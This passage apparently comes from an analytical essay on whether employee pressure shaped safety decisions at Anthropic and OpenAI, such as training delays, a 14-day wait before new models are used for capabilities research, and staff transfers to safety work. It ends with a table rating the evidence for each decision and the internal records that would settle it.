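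techtrenches.dev suspected publicity. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule, and the company had released new models ten days before its listing. It had also reportedly held its Mythos model back from February to June, a much longer delay that it had done less to advertise. This makes the timing of the announcement look deliberate, but it does not make the delay false. techtrenches.dev itself believed that the company had moved something, because lying in a prospectus is legally dangerous. METR's staff, who have seen internal records, might be able to confirm the dates.

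#### The two-week wait and the transfers

Amodei announced two other measures. After training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable, though the wait does not apply to safety research. A reader of the LessWrong post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety.

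The wait costs little if the previous model is nearly as useful. Suppose the new model lets researchers work 20% faster. Using the old one for 14 days would set them back by

14 × (1 − 1/1.2) ≈ 2.3 days

Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which on the same assumption would set research back by 10 to 15 days. If each new model doubled the speed of research, even the 14-day wait would set it back by a week. The rule would therefore slow Anthropic more as its models became better at building their successors.

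The transfers to safety work could set the lab back more, since each researcher who moves stops making models more capable. They also add people who can find faults before a release. But being reassigned does not make an engineer safety-motivated, though some of those who moved may have cared about safety all along.

No public evidence links either measure to a particular demand by staff. Zarkesh gave Anthropic credit for delaying the training run but did not say that employees had forced the delay. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost, sometimes does not, and sometimes has its hand forced in ways that are not obvious. This is consistent with staff influence but is not evidence of it.

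### Which records would settle it

In the table, evidence is strong if a credible account links the decision to something staff did and shows that leaders had planned otherwise. It is weak if many employees wanted the outcome but another cause could explain it. It is absent if nothing public suggests that staff influenced the decision, or if leaders went ahead despite objections.

| Decision | Evidence that staff changed it | Most useful internal record |
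|---|---|---|
| Releasing GPT-4o after a week of tests, May 2024 | Absent | Testers' requests for more time, with the replies |
| OpenAI's August pause | Weak | The first proposal to pause, its date and its author |
| OpenAI's September pause | Absent | Messages sent between finding the breach and stopping the training |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Strong for the researchers' findings, weak for pressure | The advisory group's recommendation and the executives' first response |
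| Amodei's September essay | Weak | Notes of his meetings with staff over the summer |
| Anthropic's delayed training run | Weak | The original schedule and the memo that proposed changing it |
| Anthropic's two-week wait | Absent | Earlier drafts of the rule, with comments |
| Anthropic's transfers to safety work | Absent | Requests to move, and the order in which leaders approved them |

The dates are the most important evidence of how much the staff contributed. If OpenAI's executives proposed the August pause on the day they learned of the attack, staff pressure was probably unnecessary. If they planned to continue training until a group of engineers objected, the engineers deserve much of the credit. Some of the relevant records may come out in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, or through congressional subpoenas after the Democrats take control in January. Representative Greg Casar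 has already said the public should hear directly from the employees who spoke to Axios.

Even complete records could miss staff influence that never took the form of a complaint. Amodei believes that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit. A chief executive who thinks so may hold back a model because he expects a reckless release to drive employees away, even if nobody has threatened to leave. The staff would have changed his decision, but the only trace might be a remark in a planning meeting about how they would react.

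Anthropic's delay may soon provide a better test of the staff's influence. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January. If engineers then report that the safeguards are not ready, but a rival has just released a stronger model and leaders want to start training anyway, we can tell who prevailed by whether Anthropic extends the delay.
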